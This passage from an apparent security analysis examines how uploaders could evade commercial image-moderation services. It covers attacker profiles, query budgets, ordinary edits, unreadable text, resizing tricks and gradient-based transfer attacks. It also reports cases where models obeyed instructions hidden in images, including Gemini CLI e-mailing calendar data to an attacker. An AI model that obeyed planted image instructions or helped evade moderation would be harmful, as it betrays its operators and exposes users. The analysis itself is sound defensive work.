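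An attacker limited to a non-suspicious input may send any picture that looks genuine to a person. For example, if a clerk at an identity service glances at each selfie, an applicant can send a selfie with soft focus or poor lighting as long as it still looks ordinary, because the clerk has never seen an unaltered version. The same applies to the rival's prepared stock photo, since the seller who downloads it has nothing to compare it with.

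A content-constrained input can be any picture that carries what the attacker needs to deliver. The Tieba advertisers could use any picture that got through, as long as it carried their advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of spammers who build an image from scratch around their message. Such an image has no original to compare it with, so asking whether the change is visible makes no sense.

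Finally, an unconstrained attacker may send any image. This model fits a fully automatic check, where no person looks at the images. Eykholt and colleagues describe a Chinese tax fraud, dated to 2018, in which two people used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photos into lifelike face images. They then used a modified phone to bypass the camera and send the images straight to the face-recognition software. The images had to pass the software's check, but if no person reviewed them, how they looked to a human would not have mattered. The case also shows that an app meant to accept only live camera pictures may also accept prepared files.

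These action spaces do not form a neat scale. A spam image can look suspicious and still bring in customers, but a selfie for an identity check has to look genuine to work. An analyst can usually find the right action space by asking who will look at the picture, what they will compare it with, and what they need to see in it.

An attacker who can choose which picture to upload may not have to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from people who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. One photo showed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and others showed ordinary objects such as a granola bar. The people who took these photos presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning.

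The choice of action space also affects which defences are worth using. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the leading defence against small pixel changes on a standard set of handwritten digits, making large changes to the background only. People could still read the digits, but the defence failed completely. Digits are much simpler than photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how a commercial service would fare, but it does show that a defence that works within a small perturbation budget may not work against larger changes that leave the content alone. The budget is also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most pictures it counts as a large change under the usual measures.

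### What the attacker learns from each upload

A query attack sends many images to the target and uses each reply to improve the next image. A reply is whatever the attacker learns after an upload. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much harder the attack becomes as replies reveal less in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They attacked a research model on their own computers, and the attack had to make the model produce a wrong label picked in advance.

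| Reply | Service of this kind | Median queries per image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Clarifai's detector of explicit images | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Top labels with scores | Google Cloud Vision | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| Labels without scores | Google Photos | 2.7 million | 90% |
| Accepted or removed | A marketplace listing | Not tested | Not tested |

The services are the researchers' examples from 2018, except for the marketplace. In the tests behind the second and third rows, the attacker saw only the top label. Removing the other labels' scores roughly quadrupled the number of queries needed, and removing the last score multiplied it by another 54. Attackers now need far fewer queries. Wu and colleagues cite research reporting success rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000. The older figures are still useful for ordering the rows, because an attacker with less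 information generally needs more queries.

A seller who learns only that a listing has gone is in a worse position than the third row suggests. The removal may come hours later, and the seller can't tell whether the model, a list of known images, a reviewer or a shopper's complaint caused it. Eykholt and colleagues make a similar point about malware authors, who may learn of a detection only when the malware stops sending signals back to them. They criticise attack research for ignoring how much time such indirect feedback takes.

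The seller who sees only "accepted" or "removed" on the marketplace can get every score from OpenAI's free moderation service. From those scores, the seller can learn which alterations move the model in the right direction, though not the marketplace's thresholds or its other checks. A threat model that lists only what the marketplace displays will therefore understate what a determined seller can learn.

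### Prices, waiting times and accounts

Requests are cheap. Google Cloud charges by the unit, which is one type of analysis applied to one image. According to *Cloud Vision 价格*, its price list as of September 2025, the first 1,000 units each month are free. After that, SafeSearch costs $1.50 per 1,000 units, falling to $0.60 beyond five million, and is free for customers who also pay for general labels. Google Cloud was still advertising the 1,000 free units in April 2026.

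More specialised services can cost more. Google Cloud's *Vision API Product Search pricing* lists $4.50 per 1,000 images, after the first 1,000, for matching photos against a product catalogue. Oracle listed simple classification at $0.25 per 1,000 images in March 2025. Even the 11,550 queries in the table's first row would cost about $16 at Google's SafeSearch price.

Opening an account with a vendor is also fairly easy. For Google's service, Capterra's *Google Cloud Vision API Pricing 2026* states that customers need a credit card, and G2 reports that new customers receive $300 in credit. At $1.50 per 1,000 requests, that credit would pay for 200,000 requests. Capterra and G2 are software directories, which can be out of date, so an analyst should check both terms with Google.

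Time is a tighter limit. According to Wu and colleagues, a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds to answer a request, whereas a local model running on a graphics processor can answer more than 100 a second. A thousand requests sent one after another would therefore take between 8 and 33 minutes through the service and under 10 seconds locally. Sending requests in parallel is faster, but only up to the vendor's rate limit, the maximum number of requests it allows in a given period. Ilyas and colleagues (2017) describe rate limits as a serious constraint on attacks against commercial services. Rate limits differ between vendors and accounts, so a threat model should state the current limit. At 60 requests a minute, for example, 1,000 requests would take nearly 17 minutes, however many the attacker sent at once.

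On the marketplace itself, attackers are limited mainly by how many accounts they have. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user after the first pornographic upload, which also limits how many queries the attacker can make. Eykholt and colleagues object that researchers usually count all queries equally, although a flagged query may lead to a block or a human investigation.

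If the filter catches a share c of altered images and each catch closes the account, the attacker needs on average 1/(1 − c) accounts to publish one image. That is 10 accounts if the filter catches 90 percent of altered images, and 100 if it catches 99 percent. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it overstates the number of accounts needed by an attacker who learns from failures. The largest Tieba campaign had nearly one account for every image, which suggests that its organisers could obtain accounts in bulk.

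### Do researchers give attackers too much?

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to compare the assumptions in attack research with real systems. About a third (32.8 percent) said outsiders could send inputs to their system and see the outputs. A quarter gave outsiders no access, and 7.4 percent accepted inputs but showed no output. Only 4.1 percent gave outsiders the model and a way to send it inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6 percent gave them the access needed for a black-box attack.

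The researchers also asked how many queries outsiders could send and compared the answers with the fewest queries each of 11 published black-box evasion attacks had needed.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
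| No limit | about 16% | – |

The remaining 19.1 percent gave no answer. Hardly any system sets its limit at the number of queries that most of the attacks need, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers can do more than they really can. But the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a system with a high limit or none also permits attacks that need fewer queries. By the table's figures, an attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24 percent of the systems, and one that needs only a handful could run against at most 44 percent, which is less than twice as many.

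The survey covers AI systems of every kind, so it cannot show how many image services fall into each row. The researchers also dropped a planned question about hidden confidence scores, which would have shown what kind of reply each system gives. They found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the number of queries their systems allowed. Existing limits may therefore reflect business needs more than concern about attackers, and somebody could raise them without considering security.

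Eykholt and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers assume attackers can know and do nearly anything, while ruling out most of the defences a real company would use. Reviewers expect a new defence to withstand an attacker who knows how it works and can query the model freely, without help from account bans, monitoring or staff who respond to alarms. Eykholt and colleagues found that all 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM software library either filter the model's inputs or make the model itself more robust.

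Attack papers, they argue, are questioned much less harshly. Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The paper assumes that a nurse or doctor has full access to the detection model and knows at least part of the access logs. In the paper's data, 30 percent of one week's log is about 24,700 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe about 140. This comparison is rough, since one visit can produce several entries. Someone in the IT department might have the necessary access, but could then bypass the detector without fooling it.

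Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. They see this as a sign of unequal standards, but it could equally mean that good defences are harder to build.

Their argument is persuasive for a company that can watch its uploads and close accounts. The main objection is that a company may not be able to keep its system secret, and two of the cases Eykholt and colleagues discuss support it. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, exposed source code and login details to the public through a badly configured server, and an attacker could have used them to download information about its models. Proofpoint, an e-mail security company, attached its model's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned, so outsiders who should have seen only whether a message arrived could also see its scores. Researchers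 sent it a large number of e-mails, trained a substitute model on the scores and used that model to design messages that got past the filter.

Eykholt and colleagues treat both cases as ordinary security failures with ordinary remedies. That is fair, but a company still bears the consequences of such a failure until it notices. Gilmer and colleagues quote older advice from Huang and colleagues to assume that little can stay secret, but not to imagine an all-knowing attacker, because that makes the threat model too pessimistic. An analyst can write down what each attacker probably knows now and what they would know after a leak. If a defence works only while a threshold stays secret, the company should be able to change that threshold on the day it leaks. Replacing a model takes much longer, so its protection should depend less on secrecy.

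### Four attacker profiles

These profiles combine knowledge, permitted changes, replies and spending for the marketplace. The spending entries are rough estimates that an analyst should adjust to the service being assessed. Insiders may have the least use for an adversarial image, because they may be able to exempt an account from the filter instead. They could also sell what they know to an organised seller, who would then belong partly in the insider's column.

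| | Casual user | Organised seller | Skilled specialist | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | The published rules | Which alterations have worked before, perhaps the vendor | The vendor, its categories and the research literature, but has to guess the resizing and the defences | Thresholds, exemptions and defences, perhaps the model's parameters |
| Can send | Edited versions of a photo they already have | Any picture that carries the advertisement | Any picture, including one with calculated pixel changes | Any picture, and may be able to change the rules instead |
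| Receives | Accepted or removed | Accepted or removed, across many accounts | All scores from the vendor, then accepted or removed from the marketplace | Scores and internal records |
| Spends | A few minutes, and one account they want to keep | Hundreds of accounts and regular working time | Weeks of skilled work and perhaps a few hundred dollars in requests | Little money, but risks dismissal and prosecution |
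| Closest documented case | People who fooled Not Hotdog | The largest Tieba campaign | The live attack on Google Cloud Vision by Ilyas and colleagues | No attack, but the Clearview AI leak exposed similar knowledge |

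## Attacks that need no model: ordinary edits, text in the picture and hidden content

Casual users and organised sellers usually have no model against which to calculate pixel changes, but they can attack without one. They can edit a photo in an app, add words to the picture, or obtain a file that looks different once the service shrinks it. An ordinary edit (a change made with common image tools and no calculation against a model) takes seconds. Making a file that changes when shrunk takes some arithmetic and a good guess about the service's software.

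### Early tests on cloud services

Researchers began testing ordinary edits on commercial services in about 2017. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) cites an earlier study in which random specks alone misled Google's Cloud Vision service. Goodman and Wei applied noise, rotation and colour removal to 100 photos of cats and sent the results to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. At some strengths, noise made three of the services mislabel almost every picture, while Amazon's still labelled more than half correctly.

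The counting method inflates the attack success rates. It counted any picture whose top label was something other than "cat" as a success, but Microsoft's service had already mislabelled 42 of the 100 unedited cat pictures, so an attack that changed nothing would have scored 42 percent.

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors on content that platforms ban, instead of cats. It reported 100 percent success for simple edits against ten detectors of violence, politicians or pornography on five cloud platforms, all within the free quotas. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits, and at how many strengths, the attacker may try on each picture. Vendors may also have changed their models in the seven years since.

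### The 2026 audit of three moderation services

OpenAI has since built its moderation service on GPT-4o, a general multimodal model that accepts images and text together and answers in text. In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues tested whether these newer services withstand ordinary edits any better. They sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch.

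The researchers used seven edits. Four have adjustable strength: two kinds of blur, a fine grain over the whole picture, and scattered black and white specks. The other three are fixed: converting the picture to greyscale, inverting its colours as in a photographic negative, and swapping the red, green and blue channels.

For each service, the researchers first sent the unedited picture and set it aside if the service passed it. Only pictures that the service had flagged went into the test. They ignored the datasets' own labels because those labels don't always agree with a vendor's policy, and a disagreement about policy could otherwise look like a successful attack. If f(x) is the service's decision on picture x, and T(x) is the edited picture, the attack success rate of the edit T is

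ASR(T) = (number of pictures with f(x) = unsafe and f(T(x)) = safe) / (number of pictures with f(x) = unsafe).

Amazon, for example, flagged 962 of the 1,000 pornographic pictures in the first test. About 423 of those 962, or 44 percent, passed after the researchers inverted the colours. The table shows the results for the three edits without a strength setting. The researchers tested only OpenAI's service, which is free, on two additional image collections: UnsafeBench, which is for testing safety filters, and Hateful Memes, a set of memes that combine pictures and writing.

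| | Amazon, pornography | Google, pornography | OpenAI, pornography | OpenAI, UnsafeBench | OpenAI, Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before editing | 962 | 985 | 912 | 704 | 1,337 |
| Greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 13.6% |
| Inverted colours | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 34.7% | 21.5% |
| Swapped channels | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 16.9% | 14.1% |

Amazon's Rekognition let through 423 pictures with inverted colours, far more than Google (about 62) or OpenAI (about 74). The gap between Google and OpenAI is small enough to be chance. The researchers treated any label from Rekognition as a flag, so the 423 pictures received no label at all, and a customer who required higher confidence before acting would have let through at least as many.

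The adjustable edits need another rule, because blurring a picture into a grey smear can defeat a filter. Alecci and colleagues used an index called MS-SSIM to measure how much of each picture survived. It compares patterns of light and dark at several scales and gives 1 for identical pictures. They set a minimum score and, for each picture and edit, kept the strongest version that still reached it. With the minimum at 0.6, scattered specks got 45.5 percent of the flagged pictures past Amazon, 31.7 percent past Google and 30.4 percent past OpenAI. Lowering the minimum allows stronger edits and raises the success rates.

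This procedure can miss some successes. A service's score need not fall steadily as an edit gets stronger, so a weaker version might have passed where the strongest one failed. In a separate test on OpenAI's service, the researchers dropped the similarity limit and checked whether each picture passed at any strength. All 912 flagged pictures passed at some level of grain, 99.6 percent at some level of specks, and 86 and 89 percent at some level of the two blurs. Many pictures passed well before the strongest setting, but others may have passed only when little was left to see.

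The differences between types of content are harder to explain. Within UnsafeBench, pictures of self-harm were the easiest to get past OpenAI's service, followed by sexual content, while violence was the hardest at most similarity limits. Before any editing, the service flagged only 23 percent of the UnsafeBench pictures and 12 percent of the memes. Both sets include acceptable pictures, so the rest were not all misses, but the low rates may mean that many of the flagged pictures scored close to a threshold, where a slight edit is enough. Hard-core pornography probably scores far above the threshold.

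Another limitation is that the meme results are informative about pictures with writing on them but show little about hate. OpenAI's service does not check images for hate, so UnsafeBench left hateful pictures out of its test. The 1,337 memes must therefore mostly have looked violent or sexual, or touched on self-harm.

The audit also can't show whether multimodal models are more robust than older classifiers, because Amazon and Google don't disclose how their systems work. It does show that OpenAI's newer design still has the weakness.

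### Would anyone want the edited picture?

Evading the filter helps an uploader only if the edited picture is still acceptable to its audience. Alecci and colleagues describe the edited content as still recognisable to people, but they measured similarity only with MS-SSIM and report no test with viewers. They also applied the similarity limit only to the adjustable edits, so they give no measure of how much inverting the colours degraded the pictures behind the 44 percent result.

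Greyscale would be ideal for the seller of the war still, because buyers are used to black-and-white film stills and nobody would suspect a trick. A colour negative of the same frame would sell badly. On pornography, though, greyscale, the edit that would put off the fewest customers, was also among the least effective, at 1 to 4 percent. The striking Amazon figure came from an edit that most customers would find off-putting. The advertisers on Tieba and Weibo seem to have made a similar judgement, since they changed the colours in under 4 percent of their pictures.

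Image quality matters less to some audiences. A picture that encourages self-harm can still convey its message when it is grey or grainy, so the greyscale success rates of 14 to 16 percent on UnsafeBench and the memes may matter more in practice than the higher rates in the table. People who already know what to look for can also undo an inversion or a channel swap exactly, so a closed group could trade such pictures with no loss of quality.

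The audit may also understate what uploaders can do. Covering part of the picture and rotating it were the second and third most common alterations in the Tieba and Weibo collection, and neither is among the seven edits the researchers tested. Advertisers also combined edits, but the researchers tested each one separately.

### When the service is one layer of several

Alecci and colleagues conclude that no platform should rely on one of these services alone. How much a second service would help depends on whether the two fail on the same pictures. With specks at the 0.6 limit, about 30 percent of pictures passed OpenAI and 32 percent passed Google. If the failures were unrelated, just under 10 percent (0.30 × 0.32) would pass both. If the same pictures passed both services, the figure would stay near 30 percent, and the second service would catch almost nothing that the first missed. The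 published rates don't show how many pictures passed both, but a platform can measure this by sending the same set of edited pictures to each service.

Account bans help against an uploader who cannot tell beforehand whether a picture will pass. If 30 percent of attempts succeed and each failure leads to a ban, publishing one picture takes a little over three accounts on average. Testing each picture first through an account with the site's image-recognition vendor would lower that number. Nearly every pornographic picture passed OpenAI's service at some strength of noise, so an uploader who tested first would mostly be choosing how much loss of image quality to accept, though the site's other checks could still reject the picture.

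The researchers also sent their files directly to the vendors, so their rates don't account for any noise that a marketplace would smooth away by resizing and compressing the images.

### Words as evidence and words as instructions

Some platforms now send their own questions to a multimodal model instead of buying a fixed list of labels. A marketplace might send a photo with a written request to say whether the listing breaks its rules on weapons. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes how PaliGemma 2, a widely used open model, processes this kind of input. One component converts the picture into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The software joins these to the tokens of the written request, and the language model processes the combined sequence. Any writing in the photo is therefore represented in the same sequence as the marketplace's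 request, and the model must use context to distinguish words that are part of the question from words that are part of the scene.

Suppose a seller photographs a real flick knife beside a card that reads "plastic stage prop". The card may lower the model's estimate that the knife is real. Relying on labels is often correct, as when a clerk reads "0.0%" on a beer bottle and concludes that it contains no alcohol. The clerk might believe the seller's card too, in which case the card is an ordinary lie. If the card instead read "toaster", no clerk would believe it, and a model that changed its answer would be making an error that a person would not.

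Now suppose the card carries an instruction to the checker to approve the listing. A human clerk would ignore it, but a model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which a model treats an outsider's text as though its operator had written it. The seller doesn't need to make the knife look like anything else.

Recent reports indicate that current models can obey writing in images, though the reports concern programming tasks rather than image checks. DeepKeep (2026) announced that models including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible, with success varying between them. In one of its tests, a developer asked for a simple information page, and an instruction hidden in an image led the model to add a login system with administrator access for the attacker. DeepKeep argues that vendors' protections against typed instructions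 do not extend to pictures. Because the company sells AI security, its account needs independent confirmation.

Sood (2026) reports in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that a harmless-looking image could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data. A Russian article from the same month, Ferra.ru's *Исследователи спрятали вредоносные инструкции для ИИ в обычной картинке*, appears to describe the same research. Some assistants carried out the instruction hidden in the image and others refused, and the result depended less on the model than on the tool around it. If that also holds for image checks, a marketplace learns little from hearing that a model is safe or unsafe, so it has to test its own request, output format and rules.

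The damage also depends on what the model is allowed to do. A coding assistant can change files and use passwords. A checker that can only return "allowed" or "prohibited" can at worst give one wrong verdict, which is what the seller wants. If a marketplace also lets that model delete listings or write to customers, the seller's card could trigger those actions too.

### Writing that people can read and models miss

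The seller may instead want the model to miss the writing in a picture, because the words themselves are the banned content, such as a threat, a slur or an advertisement for drugs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, built a test of 1,700 such images. They collected 1,100 from the open web, including communities that try to get past filters, and generated the other 600. At least two of three human checkers had to agree on the text in each image.

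In 1,400 of the images, the writing is hard for a machine to read because it is tiny, faint, partly covered, handwritten, distorted or formed by the trees and rocks of a generated landscape. In the other 300, the letters are clear but the meaning is disguised. The harmful words may be hidden in a lot of innocent text, made to look like part of a stamp or receipt, or split across several parts of the picture.

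The researchers asked each model to write out the text in the image and then judge whether the image was safe. The table shows the share of images each model judged safe and the share whose harmful text it wrote out.

| Model | Hard to read: passed | Hard to read: text written out | Disguised: passed | Disguised: text written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 9.9% | 98.7% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 22.6% | 83.7% | 64.2% |
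| Qwen3-VL, smallest version tested | 93.1% | 15.5% | 89.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, largest version tested | 90.4% | 16.8% | 90.3% | 59.9% |

Model size made little difference within the Qwen family. The generated landscapes were the hardest, and GPT-5 wrote out the hidden words in only 0.3 percent of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that processes the picture mainly picks up fine texture, so it detects leaves but misses the large shapes they form.

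The models often seemed to read the words in the disguised images without recognising the threat. Gemini wrote out the text in 64.2 percent of the images and passed 83.7 percent of them, so on these figures it both read and passed at least 47.9 percent (64.2 + 83.7 − 100).

That figure relies on a generous measure of reading. Under the paper's definition, a text counts as written out if every character in it appears somewhere in the model's response. Taken literally, this would count "kill" as written out in any response containing the word "milk". The problem is smaller in Chinese, which has thousands of characters, but in English a long response will contain most of the alphabet. The model may therefore have misread the text in some of the cases that appear to be failures to understand it.

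The success rates also need careful interpretation, because Li and colleagues count every image that a model passed without first checking whether the model would have flagged the same words in plain type. A lenient model would therefore score badly even if it read everything. GPT-5 passed almost every disguised image despite transcribing 45 percent of the texts, which could reflect leniency as much as failure to read them. The baseline rule in the audit by Alecci and colleagues avoids this problem. The models tested are also dated, as DeepKeep was already testing GPT-5.4 Mini by July 2026.

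DeepKeep's findings seem to conflict with these. It says that models can still read nearly invisible or skewed text that slips past scanning software, but the models in Li and colleagues' test transcribed under 9 percent of the low-contrast texts and at most about a fifth of the distorted ones. Both can be true because uploaders can choose their images. An attacker who wants a model to follow written instructions keeps only the images it can read, while someone who wants it to miss something keeps the others. A model's failure to read most of this text therefore does not protect a platform against written instructions.

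Li and colleagues tried two remedies. Asking the largest Qwen model to examine the picture step by step lowered the share passed from 90.4 to 83.2 percent, but it did not help with the generated landscapes and raised false alarms on ordinary images from 1.5 to 4.2 percent. Retraining an older, smaller Qwen model on half of the test images lowered the share passed in the other half from 95.0 to 13.5 percent, but raised false alarms from 1.6 to 8.2 percent.

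The retrained model could still write out only about a third of the texts. Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned what such pictures look like, so a new style of disguise might get past it. In a million uploads containing 1,000 disguised messages, the retrained model would catch 865 of the messages, compared with 50 for the original. But it would also flag about 82,000 innocent pictures, up from 16,000. That is about 80 extra false alarms for every extra message caught.

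### A different picture after resizing

Services usually shrink large pictures before the model processes them, and an attacker can build a file whose small version shows something else. Consider one row of 12 pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

40, 210, 210, 210 | 210, 210, 210, 210 | 40, 210, 210, 210

A program has to reduce the row to three pixels, one for each group of four. Keeping only the first pixel of each group gives 40, 210, 40, a strong dark-light-dark pattern. Averaging each group gives 167.5, 210, 167.5, a much fainter pattern. A person looking at the full-size row from a normal distance sees something closer to the average, because the eye blends neighbouring pixels.

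The trick is stronger on a real picture because the picture shrinks in both directions, so each new pixel replaces a block of 16. If the attacker darkens one of the 16 pixels in a light block from 210 to 40, the block's average falls only to about 199, which a person would barely notice. But a program that keeps only that pixel passes 40 to the model.

Most programs scale images with more elaborate methods than keeping one pixel. Trail of Bits, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), explains that one common method, bicubic interpolation, computes each new pixel from 16 old ones with unequal weights. An attacker can concentrate the changes on the pixels with the most weight. Software libraries also implement the same method differently, so a file made for one library may fail on another.

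The idea is older than multimodal models. *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, traces it to *Seeing is Not Believing*, a 2019 USENIX conference paper. In the post's example, a person sees sheep, but an image-recognition service that has shrunk the file describes a white wolf. Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher* credits a 2020 paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig with first setting out the theory, but the USENIX paper came a year earlier. According to Trail of Bits, these attacks mainly concerned older systems that required pictures of one fixed size. Newer models are more flexible, but the software around them often still shrinks large files.

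Trail of Bits, a security company, combined the old technique with prompt injection. Its researchers made pictures containing written instructions that became legible only when the pictures were shrunk. In their main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then e-mailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. This worked because the researchers had connected the assistant to an outside service, Zapier, in a configuration that approved every action without asking the user. The hidden text also worked on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product.

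SecurityWeek points out that in some of these cases the victim never sees the shrunken picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model worked from the small one. Before its live tests could succeed, Trail of Bits had to work out which resizing method each product used. A platform cannot estimate from a list of successful live tests how often an attempt would fail.

On the marketplace, the uploader is instead the attacker. A seller could build a file that shows a banned item at full size but a vase after shrinking, so the model would approve it. Shoppers who open the full-size photo would see the banned item. But if the site makes its thumbnails in the same way, shoppers browsing the thumbnails would see the vase, and the seller would lose customers. The seller must also guess every resizing step. If the marketplace averages pixels before sending the picture to a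 vendor that resizes it again, the vase may never appear.

The technique may better suit the rival with a prepared stock photo. If a picture of a lamp turned into a picture of a weapon when shrunk, the seller who downloaded it would see only a lamp, and so would a reviewer who opened the full-size file. The seller's appeal against the rejection would probably succeed, but other sellers who downloaded the picture would have the same problem until somebody compared the image the model received with the one the reviewer saw.

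## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

An ordinary edit may have to visibly damage a photo to get it past the filter. A specialist can calculate a much less visible change, but the calculation requires a model's parameters, and the marketplace does not disclose its own model's. In a transfer attack, the specialist does the calculation on a substitute model and sends the finished image to the target, hoping that the target makes the same mistake. The marketplace receives a single upload, and its records do not show the preparation.

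### From gradient to finished file

The attacker starts with a substitute network that does a similar job to the target, either a public one or one they train themselves. They then need its loss, J, which measures how wrong the network's answer is when the true label is y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Engineers use gradients during training to adjust a network's parameters, θ, but the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image instead.

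The simplest method takes one step:

x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The sign is +1 where raising a pixel value raises the loss and −1 where it lowers it, so every value moves by the full perturbation budget e in the harmful direction. The repeated version takes smaller steps of size a and recalculates the gradient after each one, starting from the original picture x₀ = x:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + a · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y))).

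Here "clip" keeps each value within e of the original and between 0 and 255. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label calculates the loss for that label and subtracts the step.

For a picture with only two grey pixels, u = 120 and v = 60, a substitute might compute the violence score as 0.5 + 0.004u − 0.002v, which gives 0.86, the same as for the war still. If the loss is 1 minus the score, its gradient is −0.004 for u and +0.002 for v. With a budget of 16, the single step lowers u to 104 and raises v to 76, and the score falls to 0.764. In a photo with many thousands of pixel values, each one may affect the score far less than these two do, but the effects add up because every change lowers the score.

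This substitute is linear, so one step works as well as many. In a real network, a pixel's effect depends on the other pixels and can reverse. If raising v lowered the score only until v reached 66, the single step would overshoot to 76, while steps of 2 would bring v to about 66 and keep it there as u continued down to 104.

The attacker sends the altered picture to a target with a different formula, 0.44 + 0.003u + 0.001v. This model also gives the original 0.86, but it gives the altered picture 0.828. Only a third of the drop on the substitute carried over, because the change to v raised the target's score and partly offset the change to u. The altered picture would pass on a site with a threshold of 0.85 but not on the toy site, which rejects anything above 0.5.

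### Why a second model makes the same mistake

In the example, the two models agree about u and disagree about v. More generally, one explanation for transfer is that an attack carries over to the extent that the two models' gradients point the same way. According to *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), Demontis and colleagues found that simple substitutes have more stable gradients, which align better with the target's. A target with small gradients is harder to attack, because each change to a pixel moves its score less.

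Gradients may agree because engineers train many networks on similar pictures for similar tasks, so the networks come to rely on the same patterns. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) think it highly likely that transfer comes from intrinsic properties of neural networks, since years of progress had not removed it. That inference is shaky, because engineers also kept training networks on similar data with similar methods through those years.

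Many attacks fail to transfer to the target because part of any calculated change exploits quirks of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Attackers therefore often use several substitutes and look for changes that cause errors in all of them.

### Four cloud services in 2022

Mao and colleagues ran what they describe as the first large-scale study of transfer attacks on commercial platforms. They attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and the services of Alibaba and Baidu. The tasks were to name the object in a photo and to classify a face as male or female, though Google did not offer the second. The team combined nine attack methods with substitute models that differed in architecture, depth and training, making 180 settings. Applying each setting to 200 photos produced 36,000 adversarial images for each task.

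The services return several labels from their own lists. Rekognition, for instance, labelled a photo of a baseball "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", in decreasing order of confidence. To score the replies, the researchers drew up a list of acceptable labels for each object by hand, and counted the object as missed if the service returned none of them above a minimum confidence. They also counted how often a service returned the same wrong label as the substitute.

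| Service | Object missed | Substitute's wrong label returned | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These figures are averages over all the settings that used ResNet, a common family of networks, as the substitute. Mao and colleagues interpret them as what an inexperienced attacker could expect from choosing a setting at random. Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first because a reply may contain both the right label and the wrong one. The researchers divided by all the images they sent, so the rates may include photos that a service would have mislabelled without the attack. The researchers advise against ranking the platforms because the hand-made lists and the minimum confidence (50 percent for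 Amazon and Google, 10 percent for the others) affect the results.

An attacker can do better than a random setting by choosing well. The team fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how much each choice contributes. By this estimate, the strongest method makes Google's service miss about 31 percent of objects and Amazon's about 15 percent, though individual settings may have exceeded these fitted averages. If a missed object meant a published listing and every failure lost the attacker an account, an attacker would need about 14 accounts per picture against Amazon's service with a random setting, and about 7 with the best method.

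The study also compared its results with conclusions that other researchers had reached on their own computers.

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the cloud services |
|---|---|
| Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label almost never transfer | The substitute's wrong label came back for 3 to 10 percent of images |
| Simpler substitutes work better | The effect was irregular, and a medium-sized network could beat both smaller and larger ones |
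| VGG, an older network design, makes the best substitutes | No design dominated |
| Raising the limit on the largest single pixel change greatly helps transfer | The straight-line distance between the two pictures mattered far more |
| Transfer improves as the substitute's raw score for the wrong label pulls ahead of the runner-up | The gap between the final probabilities was a better guide, and a large raw gap often failed to help |

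One laboratory conclusion, that single-step methods transfer better than multi-step ones, held up. Repeated steps probably fit the picture too closely to the substitute. The five conclusions in the table concern choices an attacker has to make, so a company could be wrong about its own service if it dismisses an attack because it failed in a laboratory, or fears one because it succeeded there.

### What the attacker has to guess

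An attacker training a substitute has to guess how the vendor trained the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues named their DUMB framework after three conditions the attacker must guess: the dataset source, the model architecture, and the balance, meaning each class's share of the training pictures. Each condition can match or differ between the substitute and the target, which makes eight cases. Unless attackers have full access, they don't know which case they are in.

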